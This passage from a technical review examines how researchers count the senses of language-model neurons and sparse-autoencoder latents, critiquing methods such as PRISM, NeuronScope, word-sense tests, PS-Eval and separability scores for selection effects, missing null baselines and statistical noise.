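Taking the best of five scores raises the result even if the labels are useless, because one of them will usually score well by luck. The paper's sanity checks measure this effect. In one, the researchers gave each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons. In another, they had Gemini label groups of random sentences.

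| Labels tested on GPT-2 XL neurons | Average AUC | AUC of the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's five labels | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Five labels borrowed from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Five labels for groups of random sentences | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| One label, with all the texts in one group | 0.75 | |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 | |

Borrowed labels have no reason to fit, yet picking the best of five raises their AUC by 0.13. Much of this is probably sampling error. For a label that has nothing to do with the neuron, the standard error of an AUC based on 10 texts and 1,000 controls is

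$$\sqrt{\frac{10+1000+1}{12\cdot 10\cdot 1000}}\approx 0.09$$

The highest of five independent scores averages about 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the best of five useless labels should score about 0.61.

The fairest single-label comparison is PRISM with $k=1$, which uses the same texts and explainer but writes only one label. Its AUC is 0.75. Taking the best of five labels raises the AUC by 0.10, which is less than borrowed labels gain from selection alone. Selection could therefore account for the whole improvement over a single label, though the comparison is rough because the confidence intervals are wide (0.78 to 0.91 for the best of five) and a label that already scores well has less room to improve by chance.

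PRISM's labels contain information about the neurons, since they score higher than borrowed labels both on average (0.65 against 0.52) and when only the best label counts (0.85 against 0.65). These scores don't establish that five labels are better than one. PRISM's average is lower than the single label's score, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a correct label for a weaker sense would naturally score lower than a label for the neuron's main sense.

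PRISM's advantage also depends on which model writes the test texts. When Kopf and colleagues replaced Gemini with DeepSeek R1, PRISM's best of five labels scored 0.71 and OpenAI's labels 0.60. The scores were 0.61 and 0.56 with Phi-4, and 0.58 and 0.54 with Qwen3 32B. PRISM stayed ahead each time, as the paper emphasizes, but with Phi-4 and Qwen3 its best label did no better than the 0.61 expected by chance alone.

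Choosing the best label on one batch of texts and scoring it on a new batch would remove the selection effect. But this would still test how well the best label fits, and the purpose of having several labels is to cover more of what the unit responds to. A more relevant test would compare the detection score for one label with the score for all five together. If the five labels named real additional senses, the judge should recognize more of the activating texts without wrongly accepting more texts that don't activate the unit.

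### Why PRISM works less well on latents

PRISM has no clear advantage on latents, even when only the best of its five labels is counted. For the GPT-2 Small latents, that label scores 0.57, the same as the best single-label method tested. For the Gemma Scope latents, it scores 0.54 in the published paper, below both Neuronpedia's single labels (0.62) and a simple method that labels each latent from its top five texts (0.60). Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than latents, and connect this with wider doubts about whether SAEs improve interpretability.

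A simpler explanation is that the method suits neurons better. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 can fire in at most about one in 200 texts of 512 tokens. At least half of its "top 1%" would then be texts where it never fires, and k-means would sort them along with the rest. Averaging over 512 tokens also makes a latent that fires strongly on one word look weak. Neurons usually fire much more often, so both problems affect them less. The better results for single labels on Gemma Scope latents support this explanation, because they show that at least some of those latents have patterns a label can capture.

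The scoring has a similar difficulty with rare latents. If none of Gemini's 10 texts activates the latent, and most of the control texts don't either, the AUC is near 0.5 or slightly below, even if the label is roughly right. This affects every method in the comparison, so it can't explain why PRISM does worse than Neuronpedia, but it makes the latents look less interpretable than the neurons.

Sampling texts from further down the activation range doesn't easily reveal weaker senses either. On GPT-2 XL, labels based on texts from the top quarter of the range were as good as those from the top 1%, with a best-of-five AUC of 0.85. Labels based on the bottom quarter scored 0.69, barely more than borrowed labels. Weak senses may exist in the bottom quarter, but PRISM's labels don't capture them.

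### How NeuronScope counts senses

PRISM gives every unit five groups, so the number of groups doesn't show how many senses the unit has. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number vary in *NeuronScope*. They collect the texts that most strongly activate a neuron from a set of chatbot conversations and a web corpus. GPT-4o reads them and writes several rough explanations that include every pattern it can find. It then splits these into separate conditions, each in the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm groups them.

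HDBSCAN groups points that are packed closely together and leaves isolated points ungrouped. The user sets the smallest allowed group size, which is two in NeuronScope, but not the number of groups. NeuronScope uses the number of groups found as the neuron's sense count. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites one description from each group up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations.

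Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The score in the last column is the correlation between predicted and real activations after the rewriting.

| Model | Layers | Mean senses per neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
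| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Llama neurons appear to have about twice as many senses as Gemma or Qwen neurons. Llama's lowest layer average is well above the highest in either of the other models. As with PRISM, the average does not rise or fall steadily with depth.

The rewriting improves the scores in every layer by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 and leaves the counts unchanged. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it sharpens the descriptions without changing the senses. The unchanged counts also mean that the neuron's activations never correct the number of senses. If GPT-4o invents a condition and repeats it in slightly different words, the two versions can form a group and count as a sense, however badly they predict the activations.

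The examples in the paper suggest that many of the counted senses overlap. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama is counted as having three senses, described as the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri with a university), towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns and cities anywhere in the world. The third description includes the other two, so by the one-phrase test this neuron has one sense. An older labelling method gave it a single label with much the same meaning, about US cities, and listed Rolla as an example.

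Neuron 8893 in the same layer has six counted senses, all related to programming. Two involve comments that begin with "#" or the start of a comment line, and two involve faulty or incomplete code. Another involves code with empty or oddly placed double curly brackets. This one seems to be a misreading of the markers that show which tokens were active, because double curly brackets also appear around the highlighted words in GPT-4o's explanations of other neurons. GPT-4o's first explanation for neuron 8893 was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". That explanation became two of the 16 conditions, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. The count of six therefore includes several versions of one sense and an apparent mistake, and leaves out a candidate that looks fairly distinct.

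### Whether Llama neurons really have more senses

A count like this needs a null baseline, the count the same procedure would give if there were nothing to find. Liu and colleagues don't report one. They could get one by mixing texts from many neurons of the same model into artificial "neurons" with no consistent senses, then running the rest of the procedure as usual. Texts from neurons that people agree have a single sense would give another baseline. If the procedure found an average of two groups for those neurons, a count of 2.4 would be very little evidence of multiple senses.

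This is a particular concern for Gemma and Qwen because the standard HDBSCAN software, by default, never returns exactly one group. It finds either none or at least two. If Liu and colleagues kept that setting, a neuron with a single sense couldn't get a count of one, and averages between 2.2 and 2.5 would be only just above two, the lowest count possible for a neuron with any groups.

The difference between the models could also be an artefact, even though all three went through the same procedure. Each group needs at least two conditions, so the number of groups can't exceed half the number of conditions. If the texts that activate Llama neurons are more varied or harder to summarize, GPT-4o will tend to write more conditions, and more groups can form. Llama's lower scores, which mean that its descriptions predict activations less well, fit this explanation. They would also fit if Llama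 neurons really were more polysemantic and therefore harder to describe.

The choice of neurons may also affect the counts. Liu and colleagues took the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which is the top 1.4% of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B layer and the top 2.2% of the 9,216 in a Gemma-2-2B layer. Neurons that fire on more kinds of text tend to have more senses, and the selection is stricter in Llama. That difference probably can't explain a factor of two, but because the study chose the neurons that were active most often, the counts don't describe typical neurons in any of the models.

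PRISM's results for Llama point in the same direction, but PRISM has the same weakness. Poor labels also make a unit look as if it has many senses, and PRISM's Llama labels scored close to chance. PRISM also didn't test neurons from Gemma or Qwen, so of the two, only NeuronScope compares neurons across these models. The models differ in size and training data as well as in family. A fair conclusion is that GPT-4o gives more scattered descriptions of Llama's most active neurons. Those neurons may have more senses, but the counts alone don't make that the most likely explanation.

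Some work on image models does use a null baseline. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) groups the 50 image patches that most strongly activate a unit and calculates how well the groups match the images' categories. It then shuffles the group assignments 20 times to estimate the match expected by chance. This test would be easy to apply to texts with known topics or word senses. The paper's baseline for how well the groups are separated is less convincing. It rotates all the vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged, so any real groups remain in a baseline that should have removed them.

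### From groups to a multi-sense rate

Because PRISM uses a fixed number of groups, $k$, it can't directly estimate the share of units with more than one sense. A unit with one sense still gets five groups, which may differ only in subject, while a unit with seven senses will have some of them merged. Some of PRISM's labels, such as "Infants, food, and crafting", do look like several concepts forced together. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of groups the labels may not capture all of a unit's concepts, or even the most important ones. The similarity score doesn't solve this, because the method sets no threshold below which a unit counts as having more than one sense. The random baseline shows roughly how unrelated labels score, but there is no matching figure for five labels that all describe a single sense.

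Researchers who work on image models have also criticized the fixed number. *SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, lists it among the limitations of earlier methods and sets the number automatically for each neuron. *DUNE* (2026) uses HDBSCAN for the same reason. It also groups examples by which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation, on the assumption that different concepts activate a unit through different earlier units.

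In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. For each transcoder latent in Gemma-2-2B, they sample 100 texts from across its activation range. They record which earlier latents and attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) contributed most to the activation on each text, then group texts whose top contributors overlap. Texts on different subjects, such as politics and cooking, can therefore end up in the same group if the same phrase activated the latent in both.

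The average number of groups per latent was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The groups reflect the routes by which a latent is activated, so their number can differ from its number of senses. No layers precede layer 0, so a latent there has few possible routes, and its count would be low even if it had many senses. In later layers, one sense can have several routes. For example, the texts for one latent in layer 12 fell into several groups with no obvious common theme. Golimblevskaia and colleagues then looked at the tokens that had contributed through attention, and found that a single description covered all the groups. The latent responded to things that the text had already mentioned, or that words such as "the" and "this" marked as known. The researchers warn that the method can split latents into too many groups and that its settings need more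 study.

The counts also can't be compared across methods. NeuronScope gives Gemma-2-2B neurons an average of about 2.5 senses in layers 5 and 9, while the route-based method gives transcoder latents in layer 7 of the same model 4.5 groups. It is much more likely that the two methods count different things than that the latents have nearly twice as many senses as the neurons they are supposed to improve on.

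Even a correct average wouldn't give the multi-sense rate. An average of 2.4 is consistent with a rate of 35%, if those neurons have five senses each and the rest have one, or with a rate of 100%, if every neuron has two or three. NeuronScope's data would allow a count of neurons with two or more groups. To turn that count into a multi-sense rate, someone would first have to merge the groups that a single phrase covers, such as Rolla and the other towns, and then repeat the process on randomly chosen neurons.

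## Tests with known word senses and known concepts

Clustering methods infer a unit's senses from the texts that activate it. Researchers can instead start with texts whose meanings people have already annotated. For example, they can use sentences about river banks and sentences about lenders to check whether a unit responds differently to the two meanings of "bank". Zhang and Wang note that directly checking whether each unit represents one concept requires knowing in advance how concepts correspond to units, as in synthetic data. Annotated sentences provide only part of that knowledge, because the annotations give the meaning of each input but not what a unit is responding to when it fires.

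### How much overlap comes from the word itself

If the same neurons fire on both meanings of "bank", they might combine two concepts, or they might respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection in which annotators marked the dictionary sense of each word, and chose two dissimilar senses of each. They then compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

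| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and "bank" by a river |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons on the target word, and they measured how similar the activations were within each pair. Their lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

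where $S$ is the average cosine similarity. If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $m$, the ratio equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$. A ratio of zero means that word and meaning contribute equally, 0.5 means that the word contributes three times as much, and 1 means that meaning contributes nothing. This reading requires the two effects to add up without interacting, and the measured interaction was small.

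The ratio was positive at every layer of all nine models, from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2 it was 0.74 in the first layer, where the word contributed more than six times as much as the meaning. It fell to 0.29 in the last layer, where the word contributed slightly less than twice as much. In LLaMA-2-13B the ratio fell from 0.91 to a minimum of 0.25, and in LLaMA-2-70B it averaged 0.45 across layers.

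Some of this is unsurprising, because a word enters the model as the same vector whatever it means. For GPT-2's raw token vectors, before any layer has acted on them, the ratio is already 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the first MLP layer exceeds this baseline in every next-word prediction model they checked, but in GPT-2 the excess is tiny and every later layer is below the baseline. The simplest interpretation is that the two meanings start as the same vector and the model gradually separates them, but never completely.

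### Measuring whether one unit separates two senses

The ratio describes a whole layer. For a single unit, Ait Hou and Hwa use an effect size called Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the unit's average activations on the two senses, divided by the typical spread within a sense:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

A neuron counts as sense-selective if $d$ is above 2. It counts as sense-blind if $d$ is below 0.5 and it is more active than the median. If activations follow a bell curve, the distributions for the two senses overlap by about 80% at $d=0.5$ and by about 32% at $d=2$. Many neurons fall between these thresholds, so a neuron that isn't sense-blind may still respond to both senses.

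In the four models with a full breakdown by layer, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were selective for the average word. Without using the sense annotations, the researchers also identified GPT-2 neurons that fired reliably and specifically for one word. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective, so most neurons that detect a word apparently do so whatever it means.

A model can retain information about a word's senses even when single neurons don't distinguish them, because small differences across many neurons can add up to a clear signal. On 20 ambiguous nouns from Wikipedia, a classifier that used only GPT-2 neurons that didn't individually distinguish the senses identified the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter of neurons.

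Word form affects counts of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect, 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the score had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. At that rate, a multi-sense rate of 50% would fall to about 45%. They consider the correction conservative because it covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

### Sense-blind latents in narrow and wide dictionaries

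Ait Hou and Hwa applied the same test to SAE latents from public GPT-2 dictionaries with 32k and 128k latents. They counted a latent as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the word's two senses, and as blind if it fired for both senses with $d$ below 0.5.

| Layer | Active latents per word, 32k | Share blind, 32k | Active latents per word, 128k | Share blind, 128k |
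|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

They summarize the GPT-2 results as 18–32%, and report 19–36% for dictionaries with 65k latents trained on Pythia-410M.

Making the dictionary four times as wide didn't lower the share of blind latents, which went from 26.3% to 27.6% when averaged over the five layers. The share rose at four layers and fell at one. It rose most at layer 8, because fewer of the other latents were active. The average number of active latents per word fell there from 18.6 to 15.2, while the number of blind ones stayed almost the same (2.7 and 2.6). This may be because a wider dictionary has more specialized latents that each fire on fewer sentences.

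Each of these percentages is the share of a word's active latents that are blind, averaged over the words, rather than a share of the whole dictionary. At layer 8, an average word activates only about 19 of the 32k latents. A latent active on many words counts once for each word. Latent 5132 in the layer 8 dictionary is blind for 232 of the 407 words, which is roughly a fifth of the approximately 1,100 blind cases (2.7 per word). A few latents that fire on almost anything could therefore account for much of the result.

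### One spelling, two meanings

A latent that fires on both meanings of "bank" can be described as responding to one word form or to two meanings. In their abstract, Ait Hou and Hwa say that 18–36% of latents "blend senses", but in their discussion they call the same latents monosemantic for a word form. A multi-sense rate would include all of these latents if it counted meanings, but none if it counted word forms.

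Their argument that this overlap isn't evidence of superposition doesn't settle how many senses the latent has. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition and polysemanticity are different, so ruling out superposition here doesn't change what the latent fires on.

The one-phrase test counts the latent as having one sense, which seems better for measuring a multi-sense rate. Otherwise the rate would depend on how finely a dictionary divides its entries, and a latent for any common word would count as polysemantic. But the label can still mislead, so the most useful study would report word-form latents separately and give the share whose labels mention only one meaning.

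The test alone can't identify word-form latents, because a latent can fail to distinguish the two meanings of "bank" for other reasons. It might fire on singular nouns, or on any word that follows "the", and so have one sense that is unrelated to either meaning. Because the test compares two meanings of one word at a time, it also misses latents whose senses involve different words, such as the invented latent that fires on lock-handling code and on "on the other hand". The share of latents that fail to distinguish the meanings is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the multi-sense rate.

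### Labels that give one meaning of a word

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, gives examples of labels for latents that respond to ambiguous words. He trained two dictionaries on GPT-2 large, adding a penalty to the second that discouraged latents whose directions could be rebuilt from a small set of shared directions. He then looked for latents in the ordinary dictionary that tended to fire together with several latents in the penalized one, since these might be mixtures. He did the same for Gemma 2 9B.

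| Word | Uses that the ordinary latent combines | What its label covers |
|---|---|---|
| too | "too hot", "me too" | excess only |
| let | suggestions, permission, "Let me now turn to" | permission, suggestion or command |
| cookies | food, browser data | both |
| flash | sudden events, Adobe Flash software | sudden events only |

The labels for "too" and "flash" each omit a meaning, but neither scored badly. On a version of fuzzing where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the label for "too" scored 0.73, compared with an average of 0.23 for its dictionary, and the label for "flash" scored 0.60.

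The software sense of "flash" is probably rare. Levinson reports a correlation of 0.173 between the firing of the ordinary latent and that of the Adobe Flash latent in the penalized dictionary. If the ordinary latent fires whenever the Adobe latent does, then roughly 3% of the ordinary latent's activating tokens (the square of the correlation) refer to the software. A random sample of 40 examples would then contain no mention of the software about 30% of the time, so even a careful explainer could miss it.

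The evidence for "too" is less clear. The two penalized latents that are supposed to divide its uses have correlations of 0.710 and 0.799 with the original latent. If the two never fired on the same token, the squares of these correlations would add up to at most 1. They add up to 1.14, so the penalized dictionary has separated the two uses only partly. The label for its "me too" latent also scores only 0.17. The four examples can't show how often labels omit a meaning, because Levinson chose them to illustrate splitting, but they do show that a label can describe one meaning of a word and still score well.

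### How noisy the effect size is

Ait Hou and Hwa had an average of 10.3 sentences per sense, and as few as five for some words, so their estimates of $d$ are noisy. For a unit that responds equally to both senses, the standard error of $d$ (before taking the absolute value) is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ with $n$ sentences per sense. That is 0.63 for five sentences and 0.45 for ten, both close to the 0.5 threshold meant to identify blind latents.

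If activations follow a bell curve, the chance that the test calls a latent blind is roughly:

| Sentences per sense | No real difference | Real difference of $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 20% |
| 10 | 72% | 13% |
| 15 | 82% | 9% |

Noise lowers the estimated share of blind latents by making some of them appear to separate the senses, and raises it by hiding some real differences in other latents. The net effect depends on how strongly those other latents separate the senses. Suppose a test with ten sentences per sense finds that 25% of latents are blind. The true share is about 20% if all the other latents have a real $d$ of 1, but about 35% if they all have a real $d$ of 2. The published percentages don't show which case is closer to the truth. Both figures also assume that activations follow a bell curve, which isn't true of latents that are inactive on most sentences.

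At the other threshold, the direction of the error is clearer, because noise can produce a large $d$ where no difference exists. With five sentences per sense, about 1.3% of units with no real preference would have a measured $d$ above 2, which is more than the measured share of selective neurons. With ten sentences, about 0.03% would. Some of the neurons counted as selective for words with few sentences are probably chance results, so the real share may be even lower than the measured share.

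Repeating the count with shuffled sense annotations would give a baseline for how many latents appear not to distinguish between senses when none can have a real preference. The comparison between dictionary widths is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because both dictionaries were tested on the same words and sentences.

### Whether the strongest latent changes with the meaning

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) presents PS-Eval, a test that uses 1,112 pairs of sentences instead of estimating an average for each sense. The sentences in each pair share a target word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as "space" does in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, the meanings differ, as when one sentence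 is about astronauts in outer space.

For each sentence, the test finds the latent with the highest activation on the target word. Ideally, two sentences share this top latent exactly when the word has the same meaning in both. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs whose top latents match, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs whose top latents differ. Accuracy is the average of the two because the test has equal numbers of each kind of pair.

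Specificity means little by itself. A dictionary that picked its strongest latent at random would almost never pick the same one twice, so its specificity would be close to 100%. The useful comparison is how much more often the strongest latent changes when the meaning does. For three public dictionaries, the published figures give:

| Model | Latent changes, same meaning | Latent changes, different meaning | Accuracy |
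|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 28% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26% | 30% | 0.52 |

In the GPT-2 dictionary, the strongest latent depends on the word's meaning, although it stays the same in 62% of pairs with different meanings. In the Pythia and Gemma dictionaries, it changes almost as often in pairs with the same meaning as in pairs with different meanings, so the test shows hardly any sensitivity to word meaning. The comparison doesn't establish that newer models have worse dictionaries, since the three dictionaries also differ in training and in the layer they come from.

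Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with widths from 6,144 to 98,304:

| Width | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.601 | 0.498 |
| 12,288 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 24,576 | 0.659 | 0.637 |
| 49,152 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| 98,304 | 0.658 | 0.669 |

Most of the improvement comes from widening small dictionaries. Going from 24,576 to 98,304 latents, another fourfold increase, lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in layer 4 and raises it by 3.2 in layer 6. With 1,112 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain in layer 6 is modest evidence at best that the extra width helps. The comparison between 32k and 128k latents, which covers a similar range, also showed little benefit.

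When Minegishi and colleagues reduced the number of active latents in a layer 4 TopK dictionary from 384 to 96, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.88. Precision, the share of pairs with the same strongest latent in which the word has the same meaning, fell from 0.69 to 0.53. The sparser dictionary was more likely to have the same strongest latent for both uses of a word, whether or not the meaning was the same.

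The paper reports that the standard ReLU design had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than TopK and JumpReLU. In layer 4, ReLU scored 0.76 and the others scored between 0.62 and 0.67. None of the others beat the 0.67 that a method would score by always answering "same meaning". But these dictionaries are unlike most public ones. The ReLU version had 531 latents active at a time, and by default the training text came from the same dataset as the test pairs. The ranking may not hold for sparser dictionaries trained on general text.

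A larger problem is that PS-Eval uses only the strongest latent, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge may reflect something other than the word's meaning. A dictionary with a strong latent for the word "space" and two weaker ones for its meanings would fail every pair in which the word has different meanings, even though no latent mixes the two. Some pairs also involve close meanings, such as saving time and saving photographs, and a single latent for both would hardly combine unrelated concepts.

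A dictionary can represent the difference between two meanings through groups of features, without having one latent for each meaning. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks a model's score for a word into contributions from sparse features and picks the eight most informative features for each sense. The sense whose eight features contributed most was the correct one in 80–92% of new sentences, depending on the model. Accuracy was about 41% when the training annotations were shuffled.

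### Topics and parts of speech as known concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use broader categories instead of word senses: four parts of speech, types of named entity, emotions, news topics and 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. They compare public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with the model's residual stream. Their "neurons" are coordinates of that stream, so the results don't directly describe the MLP neurons in a public database.

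Fereidouni and colleagues first measure overlap. For each category, they list the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculate the share of all listed units that appear on every list. For parts of speech, this share was about 38% for the hidden state, 18% for a dictionary with 16k latents, and lower still for one with 65k latents. The order was the same in all five datasets.

A unit that appears on every list may have only one sense. A latent for football could fire on the noun "goal", the verb "kick" and the adjective "offside", and so count as shared between parts of speech, although "football" describes it completely. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found that parts of speech are easy to recover from SAE activations, but that groups of latents represent them and no single latent corresponds to a category.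 If latents don't follow these categories, overlap between the categories is weak evidence of how many senses a latent has.

The same problem can arise with any fixed list of concepts. Commenters on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* discuss a unit that activates more when a system is warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic, because they wouldn't know that entropy is higher in both cases.

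Fereidouni and colleagues have a different objection to overlap, which is that it ignores how strongly a unit fires. If a unit fires strongly on sports news and weakly on business news, its activation still distinguishes the two topics. Their separability score measures this. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on texts from category $i$, $M$ the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ the entropy in bits. The score for one unit is

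$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every category and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A dictionary's score is the average over its latents.

| Gemma-2-2B | L0 | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Entities | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 | 0.349 |
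| 16k latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 | 0.564 |
| 16k latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.487 |
| 65k latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 | 0.611 |
| 65k latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 | 0.553 |

Every dictionary scores higher than the hidden state on every dataset. The same is true for a version of Llama 8B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, where the mean rises from 0.357 to 0.671.

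Width and sparsity both seem to matter, but the wider dictionaries are also sparser, so a direct comparison exaggerates the effect of width. Linear interpolation between the two 65k dictionaries gives a mean of about 0.60 at an L0 of 116, compared with 0.56 for the 16k dictionary. On that estimate, quadrupling the width adds about 0.03, while reducing the L0 of the 16k dictionary from 285 to 116 adds 0.08.

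A latent can have high separability and still carry more than one sense. The lock latent fires half as strongly on "on the other hand" as on lock code, so its activation would distinguish the two kinds of text fairly well. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. Under the definition used here, it has two senses, and a label is more likely to omit the weaker one. Separability could therefore rise without changing the multi-sense rate.

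*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticizes the score for needing concept labels from outside the model. Rare latents could also inflate the score. It is 1 whenever all of a unit's activations come from one category, which can easily happen by chance for a latent that fires on only two texts. Wider and sparser dictionaries tend to have more rare latents, so their average scores could rise without any latent becoming more specific, unless the researchers excluded rare latents from the average.

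A second experiment avoids most of this bias. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed the activations typical of one category and measured how much more the model's accuracy fell on that category than on the others. They left out latents that fired on fewer than 10% of a category's texts. For named entities, the difference was 8 percentage points with the hidden state, 38 with 16k latents at an L0 of 116, and 51 with 65k latents at an L0 of 93. The 65k dictionary gave a larger difference than the hidden state on all five datasets, and a larger one than the 16k dictionary on all but emotions. The 16k dictionary gave a larger difference than the hidden state on every dataset except parts of speech, where its difference was slightly smaller.

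## Ratings and odd-one-out tests that compare neurons, SAE latents and transcoder latents

Tests with annotated texts can only find senses that somebody has annotated. Another approach, which works for any unit, is to show a person or a judge model some texts that activate the unit and ask whether the texts have anything in common. This gives the most direct comparisons between neurons and latents, and latents usually do better, sometimes by a wide margin. But most of these studies measured whether a unit is interpretable, meaning that a reader can find a pattern in what activates it, and a unit with two senses can pass that test.

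### Human ratings of neurons and latents

Bricken and colleagues compared the neurons of their one-layer model with the latents of a dictionary eight times as wide. Co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of units without knowing which were neurons. A unit's strongest examples may not show a second sense, so the researchers divided its activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. Jermyn also saw which output tokens each unit promoted. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units.

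Jermyn first tried to form a hypothesis about what a unit responded to. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. Bricken and colleagues consider a score above 8 out of 14 quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

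The neurons in this model may be unusually hard to describe because the average neuron was active on nearly half of the tokens in randomly chosen text. A short phrase that describes those tokens would probably also describe many of the others.

The latents fitted their hypotheses less well at lower activations. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises to 98% for activations above 5 and falls to 25% when the latent is barely active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point in slightly the wrong direction, and acknowledge that some polysemanticity may remain undetected in the low activations.

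An average over their 11 evenly spaced intervals mostly reflects strong activations, which are rare. For example, if a latent's activations follow an exponential distribution with a maximum ten times the mean, the lowest interval contains about 60% of the activating tokens and the upper half of the range contains 0.7%. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of a later study that sampled in the same way, objects to evenly spaced intervals and recommends showing what share of the activations each one contains.

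*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used more raters and a model with several layers, Pythia-70M. The raters were machine learning researchers from an online AI safety group. They saw the tokens that activated a unit most strongly, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was switched off, and example texts with darker shading for stronger activations. They then described the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Some units were chosen at random, and the other groups contained the 30 units with the largest estimated effect on a task. The appendix on the ratings doesn't mention blinding or give the number of randomly chosen units.

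| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on identifying professions in biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random latents scored 20 points higher than random neurons but still averaged only about halfway up the scale. Latents that mattered for a task scored much higher than random latents, while neurons that mattered for a task scored about the same as random neurons. The latents in published circuits will therefore give too favorable an impression of the dictionary as a whole.

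The paper's "neurons" also include coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs. These have no activation function of their own, so there is less reason to expect each coordinate to mean something. Including them probably widened the gap between neurons and latents.

### Automated comparisons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used simulation scores instead of human raters in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. For each unit, GPT-4 wrote a label from five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the unit's activation on five strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

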